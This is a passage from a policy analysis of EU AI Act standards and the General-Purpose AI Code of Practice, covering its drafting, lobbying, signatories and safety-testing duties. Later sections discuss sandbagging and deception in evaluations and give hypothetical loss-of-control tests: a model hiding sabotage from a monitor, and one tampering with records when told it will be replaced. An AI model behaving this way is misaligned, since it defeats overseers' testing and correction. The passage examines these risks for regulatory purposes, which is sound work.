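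The criterion on competence and resources could also cause trouble, because the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation depends heavily on the testers' skill, time and money. A strict reading of the checklist would let a standard fix the number of attempts, which is part of the test, but not the testers' qualifications. The Commission doesn't seem to apply it that strictly. It cited EN 18286 even though the draft has clauses on both resources and competence, presumably because Article 17 is itself about how a company organises its work. Article 55 also puts its duties on the provider, so a future standard might get the same leeway.

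The European Commission has also ruled that an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is unsuitable for complying with Article 17. Many companies would presumably have liked to use this 2023 international standard, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The Commission rejected it because it differs from the Act in its purpose and in what it means by "risk". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. If a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants, for example, the risk under the Act depends on the harm to those applicants, but a company using ISO's definition could treat the rejections mainly as a threat to its own reputation. The Commission gives this mismatch as its reason for requesting a new European standard.

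### Where the other drafts stand

EN 18286 is the only standard that the Commission is known to have cited under the AI Act. The table shows the latest known stage of the main drafts, based on reports by ETUC (November 2025) and Napolitano (October 2026) and a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026).

| Subject | Number | Latest known stage |
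|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Public enquiry in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft in July 2026; the Commission had a preview in late 2025 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft in July 2026 |
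| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229, part 2 | In progress in November 2025; not on the July 2026 list of major drafts |

The last row is a little worrying because robustness is the requested subject closest to adversarial testing. The data sheet lists only major standards, so JTC 21 may have moved the work elsewhere rather than dropped it. By then the committee had published 18 documents, including a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, a subject outside the ten areas the Commission had requested.

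The Commission's current request expires on 28 February 2027. A harmonised standard must by definition rest on a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend it if drafts are still unfinished by then. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

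The rules may also change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one, which governs its requests to the standards bodies, their reports to it, its assessment of their standards, and later objections by governments or the European Parliament. A new regulation could change any of these steps directly, for example by setting firmer deadlines. The public enquiry, the weighted vote and the October 2025 shortcut come from CEN and CENELEC's own rules and decisions, which the Commission has called their internal matter. To change those, legislators would have to regulate the private bodies' procedures more closely than they do now. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, which usually takes more than a year, so the new regulation will probably come too late for most of the drafts in the table.

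## Who wrote Europe's code of practice for the most capable models?

The Commission has not requested standards for models with systemic risk, so the code of practice is used in their place for now. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in a little over nine months, between September 2024 and July 2025. EN 18286 took longer than that just to go from an agreed draft to citation.

The experts could move fast partly because they had few procedural rules to follow. A 2012 regulation governs how Europe makes standards, but no EU law covers the drafting of codes of practice, as Torchio and Goodger (2025) point out in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The AI Office designed the process itself and used the EU's code of practice on disinformation as a blueprint. Many auditors thought companies had promised too little in the first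 version of that code, in 2018, according to Zenner and Kutterer (2024) in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, and the Commission later pushed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair. For the AI code, the Commission put independent experts in charge from the start.

### The experts who held the pen

In July 2024 the AI Office invited AI companies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to take part, and asked independent experts to apply to be chairs and vice-chairs. It announced its choices on 30 September, the day of the opening meeting, which nearly 1,000 people attended online. Participants could join any of four working groups, and the chairs and vice-chairs had the job of combining everyone's comments into a text. Zenner and Kutterer had predicted that the chairs and vice-chairs would be the "de facto pen holders".

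They had more power over the text than anyone on JTC 21 has over a standard, because they didn't need a consensus and nobody voted on their drafts. A company that disliked a clause couldn't delay it by objecting, as it might in a standards committee, but it could threaten not to sign the code.

Two law professors and two AI researchers led the working group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt with systemic risk, and their work became the code's Safety and Security chapter. The table lists the leaders of these three groups, based mainly on the Commission's announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) republished in full.

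| Working group | Expert | Field and affiliation | Record in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, including evaluations | Matthias Samwald (chair) | AI for science and medicine; Medical University of Vienna | Research includes making such systems safe and reliable |
| | Marta Ziosi | AI governance; Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Studies standards for the most advanced AI; earlier work on algorithmic bias |
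| | Alexander Zacherl | Systems design; independent | Helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's technical research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems; formerly at DeepMind |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Deep learning; Université de Montréal and the Mila institute | Chair of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| | Daniel Privitera | AI policy; director of the KIRA Center, Berlin | Lead writer of the same report |
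| | Nitarshan Rajkumar | AI; PhD candidate, University of Cambridge | Co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute as a government adviser |
| Companies' internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Technology policy; Stanford University | Former MEP and member of a UN advisory body on AI; no technical safety research listed |
| | Markus Anderljung | AI regulation; Center for a New American Security | Former deputy director of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance |
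| | Anka Reuel | Computer science; PhD candidate, Stanford University | Researches technical AI governance |

The group had a lot of experience with risks from advanced models. Two of the nine had helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests such models, and two were leading the main international report on the subject. But most of this experience was in policy and governance. Bengio and Zacherl are probably the closest to alignment researchers, whose main technical work is making AI systems act as intended or detecting when they don't. None of the nine biographies mentions research on whether models deceive their developers.

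Even so, this expertise was almost certainly better suited to the purpose than JTC 21's. If someone had proposed a deception test, Bengio or Zacherl could have judged whether it was any good. JTC 21 may have members who could do the same, but its membership list isn't public, and the Commission hasn't asked it to find any. JTC 21 probably has more experience in writing requirements that an auditor can check, which the nine biographies hardly mention.

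According to their biographies, none of the nine worked for a company that would have to follow the code, whereas Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had several employees on JTC 21. The biographies also show that little of this expertise is in the EU. The Commission listed seven of the nine as coming from EU countries, but only Samwald and Privitera had their main post at an institution there. Zenner and Kutterer had warned the AI Office that many leading AI safety experts worked outside the EU.

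### How the AI Office chose them

The Commission said it had looked for expertise and independence, as well as geographical diversity and gender balance, but it didn't explain how it weighed these or who else had applied. A week before the opening meeting, three MEPs asked how it was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate code in so little time. *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (Kroet, 2024) reported that the MEPs had received no answer by the time the Commission announced the names. *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs responsible for AI models' code* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. One of the three MEPs, Axel Voss, was apparently still not satisfied, since Parltrack's *6 Written questions of Axel VOSS* lists another question about the appointments,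 dated 5 December 2024.

The announcement also left out whether the experts would be paid and what interests they had declared. The Commission had made independence a condition of the job, so its argument that conflict-of-interest rules would deprive JTC 21 of industry's expertise doesn't apply here. Publishing the declarations would have taken little effort and would have let outsiders check whether the experts were independent. Without them, readers have only short biographies, which cover past employers but not shareholdings, consulting work or research funding.

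### What participants could do, and what providers could do

The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. After each one, the working groups met online and participants could comment in the meeting or in writing, normally within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first two drafts were only five weeks apart, so the experts had about three weeks to consider the comments and rewrite the text.

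Most participants had little chance to speak in the meetings. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, participants described submitting questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool. Other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office usually took the top ten. Audience members couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat, though they could react with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, but sometimes had to do so before seeing the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants, didn't get one, and wrote down the names she saw on the screen so she could look for allies.

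Ordinary participants could therefore influence the code mainly through written comments. The European Commission later counted more than 1,600 written submissions, 40 workshops and over 1,400 participants. The submissions come to more than 120 for each of the thirteen experts, most of whom also had other jobs.

Companies that develop general-purpose models could do all of this and also attend separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, and the AI Office scheduled a fourth round for late March 2025. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) gives the reason that these companies are the main addressees of the code. This is reasonable, since drafters who don't know how developers test their models may write requirements that nobody can carry out.

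In its original call, the European Commission promised to share the minutes of these workshops with all participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it didn't share them. Suppose an engineer from an AI company tells the chairs that a proposed test would take six months. Without the minutes, a university researcher who knows how to run it in six weeks may never learn what she said, and so can't correct her.

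Civil society groups asked repeatedly for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a compromise, because the AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society.

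### The April 2025 investigation

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on insider interviews and confidential lobbying papers. They concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to get a much weaker code.

The evidence that providers had better access is strong, since the Commission itself had announced the provider workshops. According to the investigation, 15 American companies were on the list of invited providers, nearly half the total, while some 350 other organisations were kept out. Google, however, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. That was true of attendance at the plenary meetings, but developers could also talk to the people writing the text in smaller meetings.

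The evidence that access changed the code is less direct. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The chairs may have been responding to the companies, or they may have thought the AI Act required it. The investigation doesn't establish which, and many of its sources were anonymous.

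The two groups also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. These were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had links to companies that would have to follow the code:

- Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, while Wavestone was already working on the code.
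- Intellera belongs to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
- CEPS counted Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The summaries are the most worrying part, because the experts had so many submissions to get through that they probably relied on them at least some of the time, and a summary can easily leave out an inconvenient point by accident. The investigation found no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view.

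Wavestone refused to say what it did for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy, and didn't answer questions about conflicts of interest. Intellera, CEPS and the Commission didn't reply before publication. The two groups don't report asking Google, Microsoft or Meta for comment.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim seems inconsistent with the Commission's invitation, which offered model providers workshops "in addition to" the plenary. According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 about the consultants' ties, arguing that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial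 interest in the rules. This complaint was separate from the one about JTC 21.

### The months without a public text

Participants had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The public next saw the text on 10 July. In between, the Commission missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May, and the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code.

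The chairs and vice-chairs were still formally responsible for drafting the code, but some companies could apparently read what they were writing. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that a few leading American companies had had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't explain how they knew.

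Several MEPs who work on the AI Act made a similar allegation after publication. In a letter that Andrews quotes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes, even though most providers had "reportedly received the full text". They accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals and weaker provisions on risk. Experts from the working groups also told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less open around the third draft.

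These accounts are consistent, and it seems likely that at least some providers saw late versions that other participants didn't. They don't show who asked for particular changes or who agreed to them. Providers could make requests, and the Commission could tell the chairs what it would accept, since the AI Office and the member states' representatives on the AI Board had to decide afterwards whether the code was adequate. The Commission also badly needed signatures. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the big companies the code would be "a joke", so the drafters would want to give them enough to get them to sign.

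Torchio and Goodger still concluded that the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully, and called the result an acceptable compromise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic paper, says that industry participation significantly shaped the code, but it cites Nemitz and Oueslati's article, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

Industry, by contrast, complained that the code was too strict. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that its requirements went beyond the AI Act. When the final version came out, CCIA Europe (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, called the safety measures clearer than before but still "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", and gave external evaluations as an example. It also said that signing would put companies at a disadvantage compared with those that didn't, whereas the Commission says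 that signing reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty. Google and Microsoft both signed the final version, so they evidently found it acceptable.

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment that the code was adequate. The table shows the position in September 2026. It is based on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and, for Meta, on *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a European Parliament briefing by Marcelin and Apraxine (2025).

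| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

The count of 21 full signatories is less impressive than it looks, because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with models that pose systemic risk. Many of the smaller firms will presumably never have to use it. Some other companies had neither signed nor publicly refused. They include Apple, Hugging Face and SoftBank, which were reportedly invited to the provider workshops, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

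Meta opposed the code well before its text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati say that it announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, which they think suggests that its decision had little to do with the code's content. Corporate Europe Observatory gives a slightly different account, in which Meta's top lobbyist refused to sign unless the code changed significantly, which sounds more like bargaining.

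It was unclear at first whether a company could sign only part of the code. In *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Gustavo Gil Gasiola read the AI Act as suggesting that only providers without systemic-risk models could do so, by leaving out the safety chapter. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the Commission accepted this. Like the full signatories, xAI can use the code to show that it meets its safety duties, but it must show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta must do so for all its duties, including those on safety if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

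## What does the code require, and how did the drafts change it?

A company that signs the code's Safety and Security chapter takes on ten commitments. The experts who drafted them assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, according to their statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

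Keeping all ten commitments doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the AI Act, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in the official version of the chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

### The duties in order

The provider starts by writing a frontier safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for, its danger thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Before the release, it must also go through these steps:

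1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The provider must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide whether they are systemic.
2. Analyse each risk. The provider gathers outside information, such as research and incident reports, evaluates the model, works out how it could cause harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
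3. Compare the results with risk tiers. A tier is a level of danger that the provider defines in its framework. The provider must add a safety margin, because tests can miss things and models can improve after testing.
4. Mitigate. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must take measures before going ahead. It can add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, and it must then repeat the assessment.
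5. Report to the AI Office. By the day of release, the provider must hand over a Model Report that contains its test results and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but an interim version with the justification can't wait.

The tiers must be measurable, and the provider must define them by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The provider must use tiers for the four compulsory risks, but it can choose different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them.

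The chapter has no step at which the AI Office approves the tiers, the tests or the release. The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable and defends that decision in its report.

After release, the provider must keep monitoring the model and, if the model is one of its most capable, normally update the report at least every six months. The provider must also report serious incidents quickly. It has two days, for example, from learning that its model helped cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days if a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage.

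### How hard testers must try

Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the chapter defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The definition in the Commission's standardisation request for high-risk systems is almost the opposite, because it doesn't necessarily include experimental research. Under the code's definition, a provider would find it hard to reject a misalignment test just because the method is new.

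The chapter also requires good *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers might write better prompts, give the model tools, let it think for longer or train it further on the task. They must reduce the risk that they underestimate the model, and the risk that it deceives them, for instance by *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). At a minimum, they must match two things:

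- the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's own risk scenarios
- the tools and software that the model is likely to have in normal use

If a scenario involves criminals who can retrain a model, testers who only type questions into a chat window have not done enough.

Testers must get "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible, since safeguards can hide a capability without removing it. Testers also need enough computing power, staff and engineering help. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. But this is an example, so a provider that allowed ten days could try to argue that its case was different.

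The chapter also requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, whereas Article 55 doesn't mention testers' expertise. Suggested qualifications include a relevant PhD, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. For loss of control, these qualifications describe an alignment researcher fairly well, although the chapter never uses the term and would accept equivalent experience from a neighbouring field.

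### When a provider needs outside testers

A provider must also have independent external evaluators test the model before release, in addition to its own staff. It can do without them for a particular risk in only two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the provider must know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. The reference can be a model that has already been through the full process, or one released before the chapter's publication in July 2025, if the provider knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.
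- The provider fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exemption for similar models will rarely help a company with its newest and most capable model, which normally scores higher than the last one. It is more useful for cheaper or smaller versions. The exemption for failed searches is easier to abuse because it applies when a provider fails to appoint an evaluator, even if it found one. A provider that offered a suitable evaluator unattractive terms could perhaps still claim the exemption, though it would have to justify this in its Model Report.

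External evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. A laboratory that gets most of its income from one AI company would presumably fail this test, but it is less clear whether an ordinary fee for a single evaluation counts as dependence. The provider must include any available reports from the evaluators in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality agreements. It must also explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

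After the release, the provider must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, again including a version with few safeguards, unless the exemption for similar models applies. It can't train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

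### Four provisions in four versions

The table below compares the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the third draft and the final text. The second draft is the best source for the experts' reasoning, because it has boxes explaining what they changed and why. They gave fewer reasons later, and in their statement on the final text they mention only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

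| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Six: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Five: automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | Four: discrimination becomes optional | The same four, plus a compulsory search for others |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the provider can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Fewer ways for providers to exempt themselves | Required, with two exemptions |
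| Performance indicators | Planned but not yet written | 49, about half with numerical targets | None | None |
| Propensities, such as deception | Providers sort them into "tiers of severity" | Providers consider them when analysing risks | Drafting principles mention "instances of misalignment" | Listed as possible sources of risk; tiers "may" take them into account |

#### Compulsory risks

The second draft merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, which loosened the list slightly because a provider then needed only one set of tiers for both. The drafters didn't explain the merger, but they said they wanted to indicate clearly which risks came first while "allowing significant flexibility to identify additional risks". The AI Office added a note that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because the meaning of systemic risk has to be the same whether or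 not a company signs the code.

The third draft loosened the list much more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, based a sample framework mainly on this draft, and the framework covers only the four risks that remain in the final text. The draft moved discrimination, which Google and Microsoft had wanted to make optional, and other risks to fundamental rights to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". The digital rights group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) added that treating these rights as merely informational made the code unfit as a model for later standards.

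In the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters say only that they concentrated on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text. Their more specific reason was probably that the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. That reasoning is disputable, because a more capable model could spread discrimination further by taking over more decisions.

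The final text tightened the duty a little. When providers draw up their list, they must now consider risks to fundamental rights and use examples such as privacy and non-discrimination. They can still conclude that none of these risks is systemic.

Addressing loss of control was compulsory throughout, and its definition became clearer. The first draft referred to "the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". The final text describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking as possible causes.

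#### External evaluation

The first draft had a broad but vague duty to ensure enough independent testing, and the drafters asked readers when such testing would be appropriate. The second draft loosened this duty by letting a provider with enough expertise avoid outside testing if it had sufficient evidence that its model added no risks beyond those already on the EU market. The drafters explained that providers thought there were too few mature evaluators and feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", while others wanted compulsory testing. The drafters tried to satisfy both sides by specifying when outside testing was needed.

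They then tightened the duty again. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft's safeguards "considerably diluted" overall compared with the first, but welcomed that providers would find it harder to exempt themselves from external assessment. However, according to the joint letter, the duty covered only risks that providers had identified themselves. In the last round of drafting, the think tank interface asked for outside testing by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody suitable. The final text comes close to this, since 20 business days is four weeks, but it also has the exemption for similar models.

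The final code is stricter on outside testing than the second draft, even though industry lobbied against making it compulsory. The published statements don't give the drafters' reason for the reversal. The final code did drop the second draft's option for the AI Office to recognise qualified evaluators. Providers now choose their own evaluators and explain the choice.

#### Performance indicators

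The second draft made the most precise demands of any version. For the highest risk tier, it proposed that 80% of the evaluations in a Model Report be state of the art and that 50% have been reproduced. Large companies would spend 10% of their research staff's hours on exploratory safety research. The drafters called these indicators preliminary and asked for comments.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped all of the numerical targets and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". This loosened the duty, but some of the targets were poor measures. If six out of ten evaluations in a report were state of the art, the provider could exceed 80% by leaving out three of the weaker ones, which would give the reader less information. The final text requires providers to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and to include at least five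 random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An expert at the AI Office could learn more from those samples than from a percentage.

Dropping the indicator for elicitation was a bigger loss. For the most serious risks, the target was for engineers to spend 75% as many hours getting the best out of a model in safety evaluations as they had for the company's largest project outside safety. This was the drafters' only attempt to put a number on testers' effort. The final text instead compares testers with likely misusers, which is sensible but leaves the provider to judge how skilled those misusers are.

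#### Propensities

A *propensity* is something a model tends to do, rather than something it can do. The first draft listed "dangerous model propensities", including misalignment, a tendency to deceive and resistance to changes in the model's goals. It required providers to sort any they found into tiers of severity, at least one of which would be intolerable without safeguards. A model that lied to its testers could therefore have reached a danger threshold because of the lying itself.

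The second draft loosened the requirements on propensities. Providers committed to considering propensities in their analysis, but under another clause they "may" do so, and the tiers could be based on other things, such as capabilities or expected harm. The drafters explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but gave no separate reason for the change to propensities. The third draft's principles still called for measures that distinguish misuse from unintentional risks such as misalignment.

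The final text is stricter in some ways. It defines deception to include a model detecting a test and underperforming, and it requires testers to guard against this. But tiers must be based on capabilities and only "may additionally incorporate" propensities. Evaluations must cover capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as the tools a model can use), "and/or" effects, so a provider could argue that testing capabilities alone is enough.

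#### Who decides what counts as good testing

Another change removed safety researchers from the definition of "state of the art". In the second draft, an evaluation method qualified if "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept it as one of the best indicators of what a model can do or tends to do. The final definition refers instead to the forefront of research, and places the state of the art above "best practice", which means whatever providers of such models accept as best. The earlier wording would have been awkward to apply, because nobody regularly polls safety researchers about test methods, but it would have given people outside the companies more say in what counts as a good test.

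Under the first draft, providers would also have sent the AI Office their Model Report before deciding to release a model. The second draft let them send it on the day of release, because providers worried that an earlier deadline would imply that they needed approval. The second draft also committed providers to publishing their frameworks and reports, with redactions. Under the final text, they publish summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

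### A model close to a biological risk tier

Suppose a company has a tier for models that help novices plan the production of a dangerous virus. It tests a new model with biology graduates who have no experience of such work. Without an AI model, 10% of them produce a workable plan. With the new model, 34% do, which is below the 40% at which the company has set its tier.

The company must assess this risk because CBRN attacks are on the compulsory list. It must test the model with few safeguards and with elicitation that matches a realistic attacker. If its previous model reached only 20%, the new one is clearly not "similarly safe", so the company must also look for an external evaluator. It must then apply a safety margin.

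The company chooses the size of the margin. A margin of five percentage points raises the 34% result to 39%, which is still below the tier's 40% threshold. A margin of ten raises it to 44%, so the company has to treat the tier as reached. The company also chose the threshold, the graduates and the attacker it had in mind. If it had assumed a well-funded group that can retrain the model, stronger elicitation might have produced a much higher figure.

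The company's framework must describe in advance, in general terms, which safeguards it will need if it treats the tier as reached. The company might block dangerous questions or limit some abilities to vetted laboratories. The code leaves the choice open, but the safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them, and the company has to test whether they do. The AI Office then receives a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and the reasons for the size of the margin. An official can challenge the figures, but the code doesn't contain a different threshold to compare them with.

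METR (2025) published a later sample framework based mainly on the final chapter. It combines suggested wording with placeholder sections, which developers would have to fill in.

### The same steps for loss of control

Suppose the same company wants to know whether its model could escape human control. It tells the model to hide a harmful change in computer code while a monitoring program looks for sabotage. The company has set its tier at a 20% success rate, and the model succeeds in 15% of attempts. So far, the procedure is the same as for the virus test, with a risk the company must assess, a measurable capability, a threshold and a margin.

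But this test only shows what the model can do when someone tells it to cheat. To find out whether it would cheat unprompted, the company could run the office test described earlier, in which the model reads that a newer model will replace it. Suppose it tampers with records in 3 of 100 runs. The model's own inclinations matter a great deal here, more than in the virus case, where the company worries about what other people would do with the model. The code is much less specific about these inclinations.

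| Step | Fixed for both risks | Left open for biological risk | Left open for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | The provider must assess the risk and write scenarios | Which attackers to consider | Whether the scenarios include a deceptive model |
| Evaluate | State-of-the-art methods and qualified testers | Which tests to run | Whether to test propensities as well as capabilities |
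| Elicit | Match likely misusers and normal use | How skilled the misusers are | How to elicit fully when the scenario has no misuser |
| Compare | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, plus a safety margin | The threshold and the margin | The threshold, the margin and whether propensities count |
| Mitigate | Safeguards that withstand attempts to get round them | Which safeguards to use | Which safeguards to use, including any against the model itself |
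| Report | Relevant results, samples and reasons | How to argue that the risk is acceptable | How to argue that the risk is acceptable |

The minimum for elicitation fits loss of control poorly. In many scenarios nobody is misusing the model, so testers have no attacker to match and must rely on the model's normal tools and the general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques. Sandbagging is also a bigger problem, because hiding its abilities could help a model escape control. The company should therefore probably use a larger margin than in the virus case, but the code only requires an "appropriate" one.

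The company would have to report the three cases of tampering, since they are clearly relevant to the risk. But they wouldn't affect whether the model had reached the tier unless the company had included propensities in the tier's definition. A company that never ran the office test would have nothing to report, although the AI Office could object that its evaluations were not state of the art. The drafters had seen a similar problem with a rule in the first draft that would have given the AI Office the same report a company used internally. They dropped the rule partly because company lawyers might have made staff get strict approval before researching risks.

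The exemption from external evaluation is also riskier for loss of control. A new version of a model could score the same as the old one on benchmarks but be more inclined to deceive, for example because its training changed. The provider can't claim the exemption if it knows of a difference in propensities that could materially increase the risk, and it must allow for uncertainty. But a provider that hasn't tested for deception may not know of the difference.

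## Who interprets the code now that it applies?

In the virus example, the outcome depended on what counted as an "appropriate" safety margin. In practice, that word and others in the code, such as "adequate" and "state of the art", will mean whatever the AI Office accepts. A company could ask the European Court of Justice to overrule the Office, but only after the Commission had fined the company or made some other binding decision, and the Commission isn't known to have done either yet.

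Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because providers still partly set the criteria. Providers decide, for example, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible but leave them to the providers. This would make it easier to compare companies' safety margins, but officials would still need their own view of which margins are too small.

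### The signatories' taskforce

Companies that have signed the code can discuss its meaning with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. Joining is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, an article by the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI. The taskforce must meet at least once a year and had met four times by July 2026.

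The meeting of 27 March 2026 covered harmful manipulation and risk-tier forecasts, which are companies' estimates of when their models will reach the next level of danger. The fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered monitoring after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could supplement the tests companies run before release.

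Discussions like these can shape what "appropriate" means without anyone deciding it. If several companies explain that they can only forecast a tier to within two years, an official may later find it hard to call such a forecast inadequate. The Office can also influence the companies by telling them what it expects before they write their reports. The taskforce can't amend the code, and the Office doesn't have to adopt its members' views.

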